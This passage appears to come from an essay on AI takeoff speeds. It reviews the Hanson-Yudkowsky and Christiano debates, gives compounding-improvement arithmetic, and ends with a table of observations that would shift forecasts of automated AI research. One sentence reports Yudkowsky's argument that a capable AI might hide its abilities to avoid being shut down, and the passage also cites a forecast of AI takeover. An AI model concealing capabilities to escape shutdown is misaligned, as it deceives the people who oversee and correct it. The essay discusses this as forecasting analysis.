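Ord and Naam describe different bottlenecks. In Ord's, growth in spending on computation slows, which can happen even if AI is an excellent researcher. Naam's messy tasks require research judgement, which can remain scarce even if computation is plentiful. If judgement does remain scarce, Anthropic could keep progressing at twice the old pace and still need human researchers for years.

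The dispute about research judgement matters most for forecast dates in 2027. Lifland and colleagues expect judgement to improve along with the abilities that benchmarks measure, but Naam's evidence suggests that practical ability lags well behind those abilities. If Naam is right, a strong feedback loop might still start later, once judgement catches up.

### Gradual progress can still be fast

In 2008, Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated on the blog *Overcoming Bias* how fast an AI takeoff, the transition to AI far beyond human level, would be. Yudkowsky thought that one project's AI could improve itself until it outstripped the rest of the world. He pointed out that human brains are not very different from chimpanzee brains, yet people went to the moon. He inferred that a few important changes to a mind might enormously increase what it can do.

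Hanson replied that most innovation consists of many small improvements, which spread as people trade, copy one another and change jobs. To overtake the world, one project would have to improve faster than everyone else combined. But he expected growth to speed up, and thought, based on the pattern of earlier economic revolutions, that a future economy might double in weeks instead of years. He and Yudkowsky disagreed at least as much about whether growth would be concentrated in one place as about how fast it would be.

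Progress up to 2026 looks more like what Hanson expected. It has come from many improvements, large budgets and several companies at similar levels. But this doesn't show what will happen once AI can do all of AI research, which is when Yudkowsky expected the sudden change.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, made a different case for continuity. In his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*, he argued that before anyone builds an extremely capable AI, someone will build a slightly worse one, and people will use it. He defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. He allowed for sudden jumps when one missing part makes everything else useless, but thought them unlikely in a field where many people were working on each part.

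Christiano replied to the comparison with chimpanzees by arguing that human technology could appear suddenly because evolution had not been selecting for the ability to do science, whereas AI companies deliberately work on useful abilities at every stage. This is a good reason to expect continuity in the abilities that companies work on, but a weaker one for abilities that nobody measures.

Yudkowsky answered that regulation could delay the economic benefits of early AI until it was too late for them to serve as a warning. Self-driving cars, for example, may work for years before governments allow them everywhere. A capable AI might also hide its abilities if it expected people to shut it down.

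Christiano's test could fail even if AI improves smoothly. World output grows by about 3 percent a year, and it would have to grow by about 19 percent a year to double in four years. If AI could automate all white-collar work before 2028, there would be no time for output to double over four years first. AI's abilities would have improved step by step, with almost no warning in the economic statistics.

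Smooth improvement can also become very fast in calendar time. Suppose a laboratory builds a series of AI systems, each 3 percent better than the last and built in 3 percent less time. The first takes 30 days. The first 50 systems take 782 days and make the AI about 4.4 times as good. The next 50 take 171 days, and the 50 after that take only 37, though each is still just 3 percent better than the one before. By then the AI is 84 times as good as at the start.

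If building and testing a system always took at least a week, the second and third sets of 50 steps would take 350 days each. Improvement would still be rapid, but it would no longer get faster. People might also want such a minimum for safety. Rodriguez points out in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that as each model arrives sooner, there is less time to check it before it helps to build the next.

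Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* (2023) compares a continuous AI takeoff to Mount Everest, whose slopes are continuous but would still be terrifying to ski. The article describes a model by Tom Davidson in which AI takes about three years to go from being able to do 20 percent of jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them, and becomes significantly superhuman within another year.

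A "slow" takeoff can arrive earlier than a "fast" one. In a slow takeoff, early systems already help with research, so abilities run ahead of the old trend from the start, whereas in a fast takeoff nothing unusual happens until a late breakthrough. Christiano's recent forecasts illustrate how someone can believe in gradual progress and still expect it soon. According to Mowshowitz, Christiano, who is now on OpenAI's board but was speaking for himself, said in November 2026 that AI might take over within 6 to 12 months.

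### Observations that should change a forecast

The best evidence would separate feedback from other causes of progress. In the table, "earlier" and "later" refer to the date by which AI can take over AI research.

| Observation | Change to the forecast | Main reason for caution |
|---|---|---|
| The speed-up lasts for two more model generations while training and experiments use the same computing power as before | Much earlier | A few human discoveries could have the same effect |
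| The pace keeps rising while staff and computing power grow at their old rates | Much earlier, with stronger evidence of compounding | Benchmarks may exaggerate the latest gains |
| The pace falls back to the old rate although AI does more of the research | Later | The benchmarks may have run out of difficult tasks |
| Independent assessments find little speed-up at other laboratories | Later | Other laboratories may use AI less effectively |
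| Agents quickly get better at long, messy research tasks, at 80 percent reliability | Earlier | Staff may be giving them easier tasks |
| Experts who don't know the source prefer AI research proposals, and experiments later bear them out | Earlier | Good results may take months to confirm |
| The cost of renting AI chips keeps rising despite growing supply | Slightly earlier | Ordinary customers may be driving demand |
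| Scores level off on a test with no room left | No change | None |
| Laboratories agree to pause | Later | A pause doesn't show how strong the feedback is |

The first observation matters most because holding computing power constant rules out the main rival explanation, that more computing power produced the gains. Results from two generations are also less likely to reflect one lucky model. Ideally, the new models would pass the kind of controlled comparison that can reveal a stall.

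The cost of chips is a much weaker sign. Todd suggested watching it because the chips that run AI workers should become more valuable as those workers improve. Rental prices had usually fallen by about 30 percent a year, but they rose by about 30 percent over four months in early 2026. The growing popularity of coding tools at the time could explain the rise without any feedback in research.

How much an observation should change a forecast depends on how much more likely it is if progress is compounding than if it isn't. Suppose someone gives compounding a 30 percent chance. An observation three times as likely under compounding raises that to 56 percent, while one 1.2 times as likely raises it to 34 percent. A lasting speed-up with constant computing power might be evidence of the stronger kind, and higher chip prices are probably evidence of the weaker kind.

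Lifland and colleagues base their dates on the assumption that developers won't deliberately slow down by much. If laboratories paused training for a year and no superhuman AI researcher appeared in 2027, their forecast would therefore remain untested. The pace of progress after training resumed would be much better evidence.
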